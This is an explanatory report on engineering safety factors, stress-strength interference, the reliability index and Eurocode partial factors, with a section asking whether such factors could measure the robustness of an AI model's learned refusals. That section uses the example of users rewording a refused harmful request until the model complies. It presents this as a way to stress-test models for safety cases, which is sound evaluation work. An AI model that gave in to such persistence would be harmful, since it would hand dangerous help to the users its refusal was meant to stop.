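# Stress-strength interference and engineering safety factors: how they work and whether they apply to AI dispositions

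## What safety factors are and why one is wanted for AI behavior

A safety factor is the ratio between the load at which a part fails and the load that engineers expect it to carry. Bridges, boilers, aircraft wings and lift ropes all have one. For most of the safety factor's history, builders set it by trial and argument, choosing a value, seeing what broke, and adjusting. In the twentieth century, engineers developed a statistical theory called stress-strength interference, which converts the ratio into a probability of failure. AI developers now have a similar problem, because they can see that a model behaves well in ordinary use but want to know how much worse conditions could get before it stopped behaving well. Whether they can use a safety factor depends on whether the assumptions engineers make to calculate one also hold for AI models.

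### A rope and its rating

Take the wire rope that raises and lowers a cage in a mine shaft. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Wire Ropes* rules tie the strength of a new rope to its static load, meaning the weight that hangs from it at rest. For a rope on a winding drum and shorter than 3,000 feet, the manufacturer's published strength must come to at least

static load × (7.0 − 0.001L),

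where L is the greatest length of rope, in feet, that hangs in the shaft. With 1,000 feet of rope the multiplier is 6.0, so a static load of 10 tons calls for a rope rated at 60 tons. From 3,000 feet onward the multiplier stays at 4.0.

The load is whatever demand could cause failure, here the 10 tons. Mechanical engineers often call it stress, and the European building codes call it action. The capacity is the load at which failure occurs, here 60 tons; engineering texts also call it strength or resistance. Failure, for a rope, means that it breaks. For other structures engineers draw the line earlier: Galambos, in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings*, counts annoying vibration and excessive sag as failures alongside collapse. The safety factor is capacity divided by load, so 6. The safety margin is capacity minus load, so 50 tons. (In AI policy people use "safety margin" more loosely,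 for any allowance for uncertainty.)

Hoist ropes weaken with use. Mine operators must inspect every hoist rope at least once every fourteen days. They must retire it when, among other things, more than five percent of its wires have broken within one full turn of the strands, or when a test shows that it has lost more than a tenth of its strength. The strength limit lets a 60-ton rope weaken to 54 tons, which lowers its safety factor from 6 to 5.4. The rest of the factor is there for everything else that could be wrong. *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) lists what a factor has to cover in an aircraft: errors in the assumed loads, errors in the stresses that engineers calculate from those loads, variation in the material, and parts that are slightly thinner than the drawing specifies because of manufacturing or years of service.

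### Why the numbers differ

Ropes that carry passengers at speed need higher safety factors. For personnel hoists on construction sites, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Helicopters, Hoists, Elevators, and Conveyors* (2022) requires factors from 7.60 at a rope speed of 50 feet a minute to 10.70 at 600. The Pennsylvania Code's *34 Pa. Code § 7.56* has the same figures for lifts up to 400 feet a minute, where the factor is 9.75. The federal table includes no explanation, but a likely one is that a fast car jerks the rope harder when it starts and stops. The factor has to cover this extra force because lift rules tend to define the load with the car at rest, as the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes* does.

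Whether a rope meets a required safety factor can depend on how the factor is defined. The European lift standard EN 81-20 calculates it using the force in the rope when the car is at the lowest landing. Shen, Shen and colleagues point out in *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes* that a rope can satisfy the standard there and still fall below the required minimum when the car is elsewhere.

US airworthiness rules for transport aircraft require a factor of 1.5, at the low end of the range. The obvious reason is that a wing with a lift rope's factor would be too heavy to be useful. But the 1.5 also multiplies a much harsher load, the limit load, which is roughly the worst that designers expect the aircraft to meet in service. The mine rope's 6 multiplies an ordinary hanging weight. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, add that designers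 deal with scatter in the metal separately, by using strength values with their own statistical allowance, and that manufacturers deal with misdrilled holes through quality control. On their account the 1.5 is not meant to cover either problem, which gives it a narrower purpose than Ebner's list does. It does provide some protection when an aircraft exceeds its limit load. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 survived a fall of 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to five times gravity. But in 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up when it met a gust over Gotemba, Japan, that far exceeded its design limit.

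Ebner's comparison of national rules shows that a safety factor means little without the load it multiplies. German regulations from 1936 required a factor of 1.8, and the American ones required 1.5. For very heavy aircraft, however, the Germans applied their factor to a limit load of 2.0 times the aircraft's weight, while the Americans applied theirs to 2.5 times. The American wing therefore had to hold slightly more despite its lower factor, 3.75 times the weight compared with 3.6.

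Pressure vessels fall in between, and their safety factor has depended on more than physics. Before the Second World War, the American boiler code divided the metal's tensile strength, the stress at which it tears, by 5 to get the allowable stress. According to a history by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder that Oak Ridge National Laboratory reprinted, the code committees cut this factor to 4 during the war to save steel. In the late 1990s they began to move to about 3.5. By then, analysis and inspection had improved, quality control had been compulsory since 1973, and vessels had a long record of holding. The committees also had a commercial motive, since foreign competitors could design to higher stresses. One technical reason the factor started so high is that the basic rules, as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) explains, don't require detailed stress analysis. The designer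 keeps the main stress in the wall below the allowable value and relies on design details that experience has shown to keep local stresses tolerable.

### From experience to statistics

Nobody derived these early safety factors. A lecture transcript, *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, describes how a British commission asked leading bridge designers for a suitable factor, received answers from three to seven, and chose six. The US Army Air Corps similarly wrote a factor of 1.5 into its aircraft requirements between 1930 and 1934, largely because aircraft with about that factor were already flying safely. According to NASA slides on the episode, no one could have supported the figure statistically at the time.

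A factor that has survived decades of use has a lot of evidence behind it, including evidence about errors that no one thought to model. But that evidence covers only structures like the old ones, and it doesn't show whether the factor is barely enough or far too large. As methods of calculating stress improved, applying such a rough factor at the end began to look out of place. Alfred Freudenthal, a civil engineer who later taught at Columbia University, thought it absurd to refine the analysis of stress and then compare the result with a material strength divided by "still more dubious empirical numbers called safety factors" (quoted in Elishakoff, *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, 2001). Elishakoff also cites a textbook that suggests "factor of ignorance" as a better name. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) makes a similar complaint, describing engineers who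 compute loads and stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 percent.

The alternative uses several terms from statistics. Suppose a manufacturer pulls a thousand ropes of one type until they break and records the load each time. The distribution of the results is how many ropes broke at around 57 tons, how many at around 60, and so on. The mean is the average, say 60 tons. The standard deviation, say 3 tons, measures how widely the results scatter around the mean. If the distribution has the common bell shape that statisticians call normal, about two thirds of the ropes break within one standard deviation of the mean, between 57 and 63 tons, and only about one in 740 breaks below 51. Those weak ropes lie in the tail, the thin part of the distribution far from the mean.

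Loads have a distribution too, and failures occur where the distributions of load and capacity overlap, when an unusually high load meets an unusually weak part. Leancrew's *Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's blog post, draws the two distributions as curves. The less certain the load or the capacity, the broader its curve, and the further apart the designer must set the curves. A water tank can have a lower safety factor than most structures because its maximum load is fairly certain. Pugsley (1970), in *Practical Limits to Loadings and Strength and their Effects on Safety*, pointed out that in practice the low tail of capacity and the high tail of load are often cut off, and showed the value of testing finished structures and controlling what people put on them.

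Aircraft engineers came to this view early, partly because of gusts. A pilot can choose how hard to pull out of a dive but has little control over the weather, so the load on the wing depends largely on chance. Ebner traces proposals to base strength on the statistics of flight loads to Küssner and Thalau in Germany in 1932, Küssner again in 1935, and Pugsley in England in 1939. After the war, the American and British societies of civil engineers each set up a committee on structural safety, and both committees included at least one member with a background in aircraft design.

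Freudenthal had been arguing for a statistical treatment since the 1940s, and his paper for the American committee became the standard statement of it. *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure* (Freudenthal, 1956) proposes calculating the safety factor from the expected variation of load and strength, while including the economic side of the decision. His later *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) adds that if load and capacity both vary, their ratio varies too. A single safety factor marks only the middle of that ratio's distribution, so the quantity worth specifying is the probability of failure.

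Elishakoff works through a simple case in which the capacity is fixed and the load follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent of its mean. A factor of about 1.16 then keeps the load below capacity 999 times in 1,000, and a factor of about 1.24 does so 999,999 times in a million. Doubling the scatter raises the two factors to about 1.31 and 1.48. The method thus gives engineers what Freudenthal wanted, a way to work out how large a factor to use and why. But it also implies that, in the first case, about 7 percent more capacity makes failure a thousand times less likely, which seems suspiciously little. That figure is right only if the bell curve still holds far out in the tail, where engineers have few measurements or none.

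Galambos, who favored the new approach, acknowledged in 1972 that only some aspects of load and capacity can be measured statistically. The old safety factor implies that none can be, while a pure probability of failure implies that all can. He regarded fully probabilistic design as an ideal that engineers could approach but not reach.

### What a safety factor would add for AI

A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, acquires its behavior in training, when developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model tends to answer in the ways they want. A learned disposition is a tendency acquired this way, such as refusing harmful requests. Usually no one has written a line of code for the refusal that an inspector could read.

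Dispositions matter most for models that could do harm. A model's capability is what it is able to do, and its propensity is how likely it is to act in a given way when able to. A model with no capability in chemistry cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, whatever its disposition, but a highly capable one could, so safety depends on its propensity to refuse and on any outside safeguards, such as filters and monitoring.

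Some developers now set out arguments of this sort in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have long used them. Suppose a developer concedes that its model has the dangerous knowledge and argues that it is disposed not to share it. As evidence, the developer puts 10,000 harmful requests to the model, and the model refuses every one. If those requests are a fair random sample of what users will send, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the model complies with fewer than about 3 in 10,000. (At any higher rate, an unbroken run of 10,000 refusals would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening.)

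That is evidence only about the conditions of the test. A rope that has lifted 10 tons ten thousand times might break at 11 tons or at 60, and the only way to find out is to pull a similar rope until it breaks. A safety factor for a disposition would measure how far conditions can worsen before the behavior fails. Suppose persistent users reword a refused request at most ten times, and the model complies only after sixty rewordings. The factor would be 6, the same as for a rope that lifts 10 tons and breaks at 60. A developer could then say something about how the model would respond to users more persistent than any in the test, and a regulator could set a minimum factor.

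The trouble with the example is that rewordings may not be to a refusal what tons are to a rope. One clever phrasing might succeed where sixty dull ones fail. The rope's factor is informative because four assumptions hold well enough for ropes. Each of them has failed somewhere in engineering, and each is open to doubt for a learned disposition:

1. The load is a single quantity, as weight is for a rope, so that engineers can say which of two conditions is the more severe.
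2. Engineers know the distributions of load and capacity, including enough of the tails to say how often a high load will meet a low capacity.
3. Capacity declines gradually, so that a part with a comfortable factor today still has most of it at the next inspection.
4. Signs of coming failure, such as broken wires in a rope, appear early enough for someone to act on them.

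## How overlapping load and capacity give a probability of failure

Suppose an engineer picks a part at random from a factory's output and puts it under a load picked at random from all the loads such parts meet. The probability of failure is the chance that the load exceeds the part's capacity. *The Stress-Strength Model And Its Generalizations*, a book on the statistics of the problem, names Birnbaum in 1956 as perhaps one of the first to treat it this way. Birnbaum considered a mass-produced component whose strength varies from copy to copy, installed in a machine where the peak stress on it is unpredictable.

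### Averaging over the loads

*Stress-Strength interference*, a manual page for the Python library reliability, gives an example in which capacity has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 7, and load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6. Both follow the normal bell curve. The page gives no units, so this report uses tons. The safety factor is 2.

Begin with a single load, say 26 tons. The part fails if its capacity is below 26, which is two standard deviations under the mean, and about 2.3 percent of parts are that weak. At 32 tons the share is 12.7 percent. These figures can't simply be added up, because a load of 32 tons is much rarer than one of 26. Each has to count in proportion to how often its load occurs. Cutting the loads into bands gives a rough answer by hand:

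| Load (tons) | Share of loads | Parts too weak at mid-band | Contribution to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 17 | 30.9% | about 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 17–23 | 38.3% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 23–29 | 24.2% | 2.3% | 0.55% |
| 29–35 | 6.1% | 12.7% | 0.77% |
| 35–41 | 0.6% | 38.8% | 0.23% |
| over 41 | 0.02% | about 72% | 0.02% |

The last column adds up to about 1.65 percent. With narrower bands, the total falls toward the exact figure of 1.50 percent. Around four fifths of the failures come from loads between 23 and 35 tons, because ordinary loads seldom fall on a part weak enough to break and the very highest loads are too rare to contribute much.

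Making the bands infinitely narrow turns the sum into the interference integral:

probability of failure = ∫ F(x) f(x) dx

Here f(x) is the height of the load curve at x, so f(x) dx is the share of loads in a narrow interval of width dx, and F(x) is the probability that capacity is below x. Xie, Wang and Lin (2008), in *System fatigue reliability modelling under stochastic cyclic load*, also describe the calculation as an average over stresses, each with its own reliability.

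Engineers can also fix a capacity first, find the probability that the load exceeds it, and average over capacities. The answer is the same, so they use whichever order makes the algebra easier. Auburn University's *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength* uses this second order for a part with a mean capacity of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The load has a mean of 50 and an exponential distribution, meaning many small loads and a long tail of large ones. The safety factor is again 2, but the part fails 13.8 percent of the time. The failure rate would still be 13.5 percent if every part had a capacity of exactly 100, but it would drop to about 1 in 3.5 million if instead every load were exactly 50. Nearly all the risk in this design comes from variation in the load, so making the parts more uniform would barely reduce it.

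### Why the shaded overlap is not the answer

The usual diagram shows the load curve on the left, the capacity curve on the right, and a shaded patch where they overlap. The area of that patch does not equal the probability of failure, although the two are easy to confuse. For the 40-ton part, the area is about 12 percent, which is eight times the actual probability.

The area where the load and capacity curves overlap is not the probability of failure, as a reader of the engineering website Accendo Reliability showed with a counterexample. If load and capacity have identical distributions, the curves overlap completely and the area is 1, but the load exceeds the capacity only half the time. The site's author agreed, explaining that a high load doesn't make the part weak, so most high loads fall on parts that can bear them.

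The area of the patch is an upper limit on the probability of failure. The curves for the 40-ton part cross at about 29.6 tons, and the part can fail only if the load is above that point or the capacity is below it. The area of the patch is the sum of those two probabilities. But when one of these happens, the part usually survives, because the other quantity is near its typical value. Quanterion's *Interference Stress/Strength Analysis* therefore treats the overlap as a qualitative sign that failure is possible, and calculates the probability separately. The overlap is a weak sign for normal curves, because they never reach zero and so overlap at any safety factor.

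A better picture plots capacity on one axis and load on the other, as Haukaas (2024) does in *The Basic Reliability Problem*. Each point represents a part with a particular capacity under a particular load. More likely pairings are plotted higher, forming a hill centered here on a capacity of 40 and a load of 20. The diagonal line where capacity equals load is the limit state, the boundary between acceptable behavior and failure. The probability of failure is the share of the hill's volume on the side where load exceeds capacity.

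### The formula for two bell curves

When load and capacity are both normal and independent of each other, no one has to work out the integral. The safety margin, capacity minus load, is then normal too. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances. Failure means a margin below zero, so

probability of failure = Φ(−z), where z = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(capacity SD² + load SD²)

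SD stands for standard deviation, and Φ(−z) is the share of a normal distribution more than z standard deviations below its mean. In this simple case, z is also the reliability index, β, for which design codes set targets.

For the 40-ton part, the margin has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √(49 + 36), or 9.2. Zero is therefore 2.17 standard deviations below the mean, which gives the 1.5 percent probability of failure. Suppose the means stay at 40 and 20, but better control of manufacturing and of what people hang on the part reduces both standard deviations to 3. The margin's standard deviation then falls to 4.2, zero is 4.71 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of failure is about 1 in 800,000.

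Both designs have a safety factor of 2, but one is about 12,000 times as likely to fail as the other. (The shaded patch would be even more misleading for the second design, overstating its probability of failure by a factor of about 700.) Chakraborty points out in *Introduction to Structural Reliability* that designs with different safety factors can also have the same probability of failure. If both standard deviations are 3, a capacity of about 29.2 tons, which gives a safety factor of only 1.46, is enough to match the first design's 1.5 percent.

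The safety factor still matters, but its effect on reliability depends on the scatter. *Links between the factor-of-safety and the reliability methods of design*, by Latcha and Der Hovanesian, shows how to convert between a safety factor and a reliability. It also notes that some textbook authors considered the size of the factor irrelevant once a designer works with reliability. If the load is fixed and capacity has a standard deviation of 8 percent of its mean, an estimate they cite for low-carbon steel, a factor of 1.11 gives 90 percent reliability and a factor of 1.5 leaves about 15 failures in a million. A factor of 1 always gives 50 percent reliability in their formulas, because half the parts are then weaker than the load.

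### Working with the ratio

Suppose the standard deviation of capacity stays at 25 percent of the mean, however strong the designer makes the part. Under the normal formula, raising the safety factor can then never bring the probability of failure below about 1 in 32,000. This is because the bell curve extends below zero, so the formula gives about 1 part in 32,000 a negative capacity, which no real part can have.

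The lognormal distribution avoids this. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which means that it can't be negative and that it varies by multiplication, so that twice the typical value is as likely a departure as half of it. JCSS's *Reliability Analysis Principles*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, advises that material properties can often be treated this way. Failure still means that load exceeds capacity, but it is now convenient to express this as a ratio of capacity to load below 1, or a logarithm of that ratio below zero. If load and capacity are independent and both lognormal, the logarithm of the ratio is normal, and

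probability of failure = Φ(−ln(median capacity / median load) / √(a² + b²))

where a and b are the standard deviations of the logarithms of capacity and load. For modest scatter these are close to the percentage scatter, so that 0.07 means roughly 7 percent. The safety factor, defined here by medians, now appears directly in the formula. Doubling both capacity and load changes nothing. Auburn University's notes take an example with medians of 8.1 and 5.5 and log standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.15. The factor is 1.47 and the probability of failure comes to just under 1 percent.

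Most other pairs of distributions are harder to work with. Reliability engineers often use the Weibull distribution because its shape is adjustable, but Baro-Tijerina, Piña-Monárrez and Villa-Covarrubias note in *Stress-strength Weibull analysis with different shape parameter β and probabilistic safety factor* that no general closed formula exists when load and capacity have different shapes. A computer can evaluate the integral numerically, or draw random pairs of load and capacity and count the failures. Counting requires many draws when failures are rare. A program would have to draw about 80 million pairs to see a hundred failures of the second 40-ton design.

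### Many loads on one part

So far, each part has been loaded only once. A crane rope is loaded thousands of times, so a probability of failure means little without a stated number of uses or years. Freudenthal made this point in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, where he called designing for infinite life as unrealistic as designing for zero probability of failure.

If a part's capacity stays the same, it survives n loads if it survives the largest of them. If the loads are independent, the probability that all n stay below some value is the probability for one load raised to the power n. Freudenthal, Garretts and Shinozuka (1966), in *The Analysis of Structural Safety*, worked out the consequences for loads that arrive at fixed intervals and loads that arrive at random, with a transmission tower and an aircraft wing as examples.

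The simplest case is a capacity that is known exactly. Auburn University's notes describe a dam that holds back 20 feet of water. Floods come once every two years on average, with exponentially distributed heights that average 4 feet. Any one flood has a 0.67 percent chance of topping 20 feet. The probability of failure is 3.3 percent over ten years and 6.5 percent over twenty. To bring the twenty-year figure down to 1 percent, the dam would have to hold back about 27.6 feet. Because the dam's height is already known, surviving one flood doesn't change the estimated risk from the next.

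For most parts, such as a rope, we know only the distribution of capacities for the type, and each part's own capacity is the same under every load. The second column below shows the results of putting the first 40-ton design through n independent loads. The third shows what would happen if every load carried a separate 1.5 percent risk of failure, as if the part were replaced with a new random one each time.

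| Number of loads | Same part throughout | New part each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 25% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 47% | almost 100% |

The probability of failure rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the number of loads increases. It also rises for the low-scatter design, from about 1 in 800,000 for one load to about 1 in 1,300 for a thousand.

The columns differ because failures are not independent from one use to the next, even when the loads are independent. If the parts of the first design that broke under their first load had each met a different random load instead, about 20 percent would still have broken, compared with 1.5 percent of parts in general, because many of the parts that broke were weak. A part that has survived one load has a 1.2 percent chance of failing at the next, since some of the weakest parts have already broken. Yao (1980),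 in *Reliability Considerations for Fatigue Analysis and Design of Structures*, cites a related observation by Shinozuka that a member weak at one stress level is likely to be weak at others.

Wang, Kang and Xie (2009), in *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Systems with Common Cause Failure Under Random Load*, found the same pattern in simulated systems whose strength never changed. The probability of having survived fell over time, as it must, but so did the hazard rate, which is the rate of failure among the systems still working. A batch of parts can therefore have fewer failures each month even though no part gets stronger.

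Wang and colleagues also considered parts that share a load. If a second part built to the first design stands ready to take the whole load when the first one breaks, both will fail about once in 580 loads. Multiplying the 1.5 percent chance of failure by itself gives about once in 4,400, which is too low because a load that breaks the first part is probably a heavy one, and the backup has to carry the same load.

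Loads can also depend on each other. Gusts in one storm resemble one another more than gusts from different years, so a thousand gusts may amount to far fewer independent trials. JCSS treats this correlation over time as a major part of modeling wind and other varying loads. It often makes more sense to use the distribution of each year's largest load.

### What the calculation takes for granted

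Load and capacity must ordinarily be measured on the same scale, so a voltage is compared with a capacity in volts. Many kinds of load can be used. *Optimal Designs in Multicomponent Stress Strength Reliability* (2026) lists temperatures, voltages and pressures among those that engineers put into the model. Xie and colleagues argue that, because the integral is an average over loads, it also works when the second quantity is in a different unit, provided it is a function of the first. For example, the number of cycles a part lasts is a function of the stress in each cycle. Someone must still be able to put the loads on a scale and find the probability of failure at each point on it.

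Calculating the probability of failure requires knowing the shapes of the load and capacity distributions, as well as their means and standard deviations. Auburn University's notes give an example where the standard deviation is 2.4 percent of the mean for capacity and 1.8 percent for load. Guaranteeing 99.9 percent reliability whatever the shapes of the distributions would take a safety factor of about 19. If both are bell curves, 1.10 is enough. Latcha and Der Hovanesian call the lack of statistical data the major drawback of the reliability method, and note that even the standard deviation of a material's strength is often unavailable. JCSS describes the resulting probability as a point estimate that depends on the modeling assumptions used.

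Load and capacity must also be independent. In the integral, F(x) is the share of all parts weaker than x, and the calculation applies it unchanged to the parts that actually meet a load of x. This can easily be wrong. On a hot afternoon a power line carries more current for air conditioning, and it can also safely carry less, because the air cools it less well. For two normal variables the correction is simple when their joint distribution is normal too. The variance of the margin becomes

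capacity SD² + load SD² − 2 × correlation × capacity SD × load SD

The first design's probability of failure rises from 1.5 percent to 3.8 percent if load and capacity have a correlation of −0.5, meaning that high loads tend to fall on weak parts. It drops to 0.11 percent if the correlation is +0.5, as when a crew saves its best ropes for the heaviest lifts. The separate distributions of load and capacity are the same in all these cases, and so is the safety factor.

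Finally, the table of repeated loads is valid only if a part is as strong at its thousandth load as at its first. When Wang and colleagues let strength decline slowly in their model, the hazard rate fell at first, as the weak systems failed, and later rose as the surviving systems weakened.

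## The reliability index and the factors in design codes

The interference integral needs the full distributions of load and capacity, but engineers often have little more than a mean and a standard deviation for each. They can calculate the reliability index, β, from those figures alone. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, trace the approach to a German book that M. Mayer published in 1926. Engineers made little use of it until the 1960s, when Allin Cornell and others revived it. Committees that write building codes now choose a target value of β and convert it into factors on the loads and on the capacity, which designers can apply without having to calculate a probability.

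### One part, four answers

The index starts from a limit state function, g, which takes the quantities that affect safety and gives a positive number if the structure behaves acceptably, a negative number if it fails, and zero on the boundary. For one load on one part, the obvious choice is g = capacity − load. A function for a beam might include its span, depth, steel strength and several loads. A beam that can fail by breaking or by sagging too far needs a separate function for each type of failure.

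Because load and capacity vary, g varies too. Cornell's index is

β = mean of g / standard deviation of g

When g is capacity − load, β is the z of the previous section, which was 2.17 for the first 40-ton design. If engineers don't know whether g follows a bell curve, they can't convert β into a probability, but they can still use it to rank designs.

The trouble is that there are many ways to write the same limit state. Each function in this table is zero when capacity equals load and negative when load is greater, so all four describe exactly the same failures of the same part:

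| Limit state function | Mean | Standard deviation | β | Φ(−β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capacity − load | 20 | 9.2 | 2.17 | 1.5% |
| ln(capacity / load) | 0.69 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| capacity / load − 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 7.5% |
| (capacity − load)³ | 8,000 | 11,063 | 0.72 | 23.5% |

The last three functions are curved. To find their means and standard deviations, early users of the index replaced each curve with a straight line that touches it at the average load and capacity. Ditlevsen and Madsen give the cube as an example, and cubing always divides the index by three. Nobody would choose the cube in practice, but engineers used both the difference and the logarithm. The logarithm appears in *Load and resistance factor design*, an account of the American steel rules. According to Ditlevsen and Madsen, the ambiguity did little harm at first, because engineers were comparing similar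 members with a single formula. It mattered once they wanted to compare different kinds of structure.

Ditlevsen and Niels Lind pointed out the problem in the early 1970s, and Lind and A. M. Hasofer published a solution in 1974. They measured each quantity in standard deviations from its own mean, so a capacity of 33 tons becomes −1 and a load of 26 tons becomes +1. The typical state, with both quantities at their means, is then the zero point of the graph, and the limit state is a line. Hasofer and Lind defined β as the shortest distance from the zero point to that line. All four functions in the table give the same line and therefore the same β, 2.17.

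The nearest point on the line lies 1.65 standard deviations below the mean capacity and 1.41 above the mean load, where load and capacity both equal 28.5 tons. On these scales, combinations become less likely at the same rate in every direction from the zero point, so the nearest failure is also the most likely one. Engineers call it the design point.

### The first-order reliability method

With more variables, or a curved limit state, engineers have to search for the design point. Köhler (2021), in *Aspects of Structural Safety*, demonstrates the search on a thin steel rod in tension. The stress at which the steel yields has a mean of 350 newtons per square millimeter and a standard deviation of 35. The rod's cross-section has a mean of 10 square millimeters and a standard deviation of 1, and the load has a mean of 1,500 newtons and a standard deviation of 300. All three are normal and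 independent. The limit state function is

g = yield stress × area − load

The first-order reliability method then goes as follows:

1. Convert every variable to standard deviations from its mean. If a variable does not follow a bell curve, match percentiles instead, so that a load at its 99th percentile becomes 2.33. (Correlated variables need a further step to separate them.)
2. Guess a design point and calculate how steeply g changes there with each variable.
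3. Use those slopes to find a better point, and repeat until the point stops moving. Köhler starts from a guess of β = 3, and the next values are 3.67, 3.740 and 3.744, settling at 3.745.
4. Read off β as the distance from the zero point, and the sensitivity of each variable from the direction of the design point.

The most likely combination of values at which the rod fails is a yield stress of about 276 megapascals, an area of 7.9 square millimetres and a load of 2,184 newtons. The probability of failure is about 9 in 100,000. Cornell's formula, which uses a linear approximation of g at the average values, gives a lower β of 3.46 and a probability of failure three times as high.

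The sensitivities, written α, are −0.56 for yield stress, −0.56 for area and 0.61 for load. A minus sign means that low values are dangerous. The squares add up to 1, so we can read them as shares of the uncertainty. Yield stress and area each account for about 31 percent, and load accounts for about 37 percent. An engineer who wanted a safer rod without using more steel would start by controlling the load.

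The method is "first-order" because it treats the limit state as flat at the design point. For the rod, correcting for the curvature raises the failure probability by only about a tenth. The error can be much larger in other problems. Ditlevsen and Madsen consider a round safe region with a radius of 3 standard deviations, so that failure lies equally close in every direction. The method gives β = 3 and a failure probability of 0.13 percent, however many variables there are. The true probability is 1.1 percent with two variables and 53 percent with ten. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, adds that the search may settle on a point that is only the nearest in its own neighborhood. Engineers notice when a search fails to settle at all, but they can easily miss this error and the error from curvature.

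### From a target to a factor

Few designers run this search for an ordinary building. They use partial factors, each of which applies to the characteristic value of one load or one capacity. A characteristic value is a percentile that the code specifies. In the Eurocodes, the European standards for structures, it is typically the 5th percentile for a material's strength and the middle value for a permanent load such as the building's own weight. For a variable load such as snow, it is typically the level that has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in a year. The designer multiplies the characteristic loads by their factors, divides the characteristic capacity by its factor, and checks that the reduced capacity is at least as large as the increased load.

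Ideally the factors would turn the characteristic values into the design point. A structure that only just passed the check would then have exactly the target β. But the design point depends on the sensitivities, which depend on the structure, and the designer hasn't finished designing it. The Eurocodes avoid this circle by fixing the sensitivities in advance, at 0.8 for capacity and 0.7 for load. For normal variables the design values are then

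design load = mean load × (1 + 0.7 × β × V of load)

design capacity = mean capacity × (1 − 0.8 × β × V of capacity)

where V is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

Suppose a committee wants a β of 3.8 over fifty years for steel hangers. The largest load on a hanger in that time has a mean of 20 tons and a V of 0.15, and the hanger's capacity has a V of 0.10. The design load is 20 × (1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.15), or 28.0 tons. If the characteristic load is the mean, as in the scheme Vrouwenvelder describes, the load factor is 28.0 / 20 = 1.40. The design capacity is 0.696 of the mean capacity and the 5th percentile is 0.836 of it, so the capacity factor is 0.836 / 0.696 = 1.20.

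A designer now needs only those two factors. The hanger must have a characteristic capacity of 20 × 1.40 × 1.20 = 33.6 tons, which means an average capacity of 40.2 tons. The traditional safety factor, average capacity divided by average load, is 2.0.

The true β of this hanger is 4.03, a little above the target, so its probability of failure is about 1 in 36,000 instead of the target's 1 in 14,000. An average capacity of 38.6 tons would have been enough to meet the target. The difference comes from the fixed sensitivities, whose squares add up to 1.13, whereas the squares of true sensitivities add up to 1. The excess is deliberate because it lets one pair of values serve many structures. The pair meets the target whenever the standard deviation of the load is between about 0.4 and 1.8 times that of the capacity. Where one variable dominates, Köhler's notes give it a sensitivity of 1 and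 give minor variables 0.4 times the standard value.

Separate factors also keep reliability more even than a single factor can. Köhler shows this with a beam that carries its own weight and a load at its center. In longer beams, more of the bending comes from the weight, which is easier to predict than the load. A single safety factor of 2.20 comes closest overall to the target β of 4.2. By Köhler's formulas, it gives a β of about 3.6 for a 6-meter beam and 4.5 for a 30-meter one, so the short beam is more than fifty times as likely to fail. With three partial factors (1.08 on strength, 1.38 on weight and 1.35 on the central load), β stays within 0.1 of the target at both lengths.

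### The targets in Europe and the United States

EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the basis for all the others, recommends targets according to how serious a failure would be. These are the values from its 2002 edition, with the probabilities they stand for:

| Consequences of failure | β over 50 years | Probability | β over 1 year | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
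| Medium | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 |
| High | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million |

A β of 3.8 therefore means about 7 failures per 100,000 structures in fifty years. The one-year targets match the fifty-year ones only if each year is an independent trial. The years are not independent for a building, just as repeated loads are not independent trials for a rope, so the one-year target is stricter. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* also found the annual requirement conservative.

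A new edition of EN 1990 came out on 22 March 2023, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *EN 1990:2023* (2023). It is part of the second generation of Eurocodes, which is replacing the first. Formichi (2025), chair of the responsible committee, describes the changes in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*. The central target for the reliability index remains 3.8 over fifty years, and national authorities decide which target applies. The main load factors also stay the same, at 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones. The committee added a consequence class at each end of the scale. The numbers may still change, since Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, describe the discussion of target levels as ongoing.

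In principle, the target should also depend on the cost of making the structure safer. Vrouwenvelder writes the total cost as the cost of building plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure, and the best design minimizes this total. Strengthening a finished building costs far more than strengthening a new one at the design stage, so JCSS's *Target Reliability* advises a lower target for existing structures. The targets in the table do not vary with cost, and EN 1990 does not explain whether they come from economics or from a limit on the risk to life. Vrouwenvelder regards this gap as an unsolved problem for code writers.

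In the United States, the 2022 edition of ASCE 7, the national standard for loads on buildings, lists a target β of 3.0 over fifty years for an ordinary building, or about 1 failure in 740. That target applies to failures that are neither sudden nor likely to spread. The targets for other failures are higher, and earthquakes have separate rules. The American and European figures come from different assumptions about loads and materials, so comparing them means little, even though the American failure rate is almost twenty times the European one.

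### Tuning new rules to old buildings

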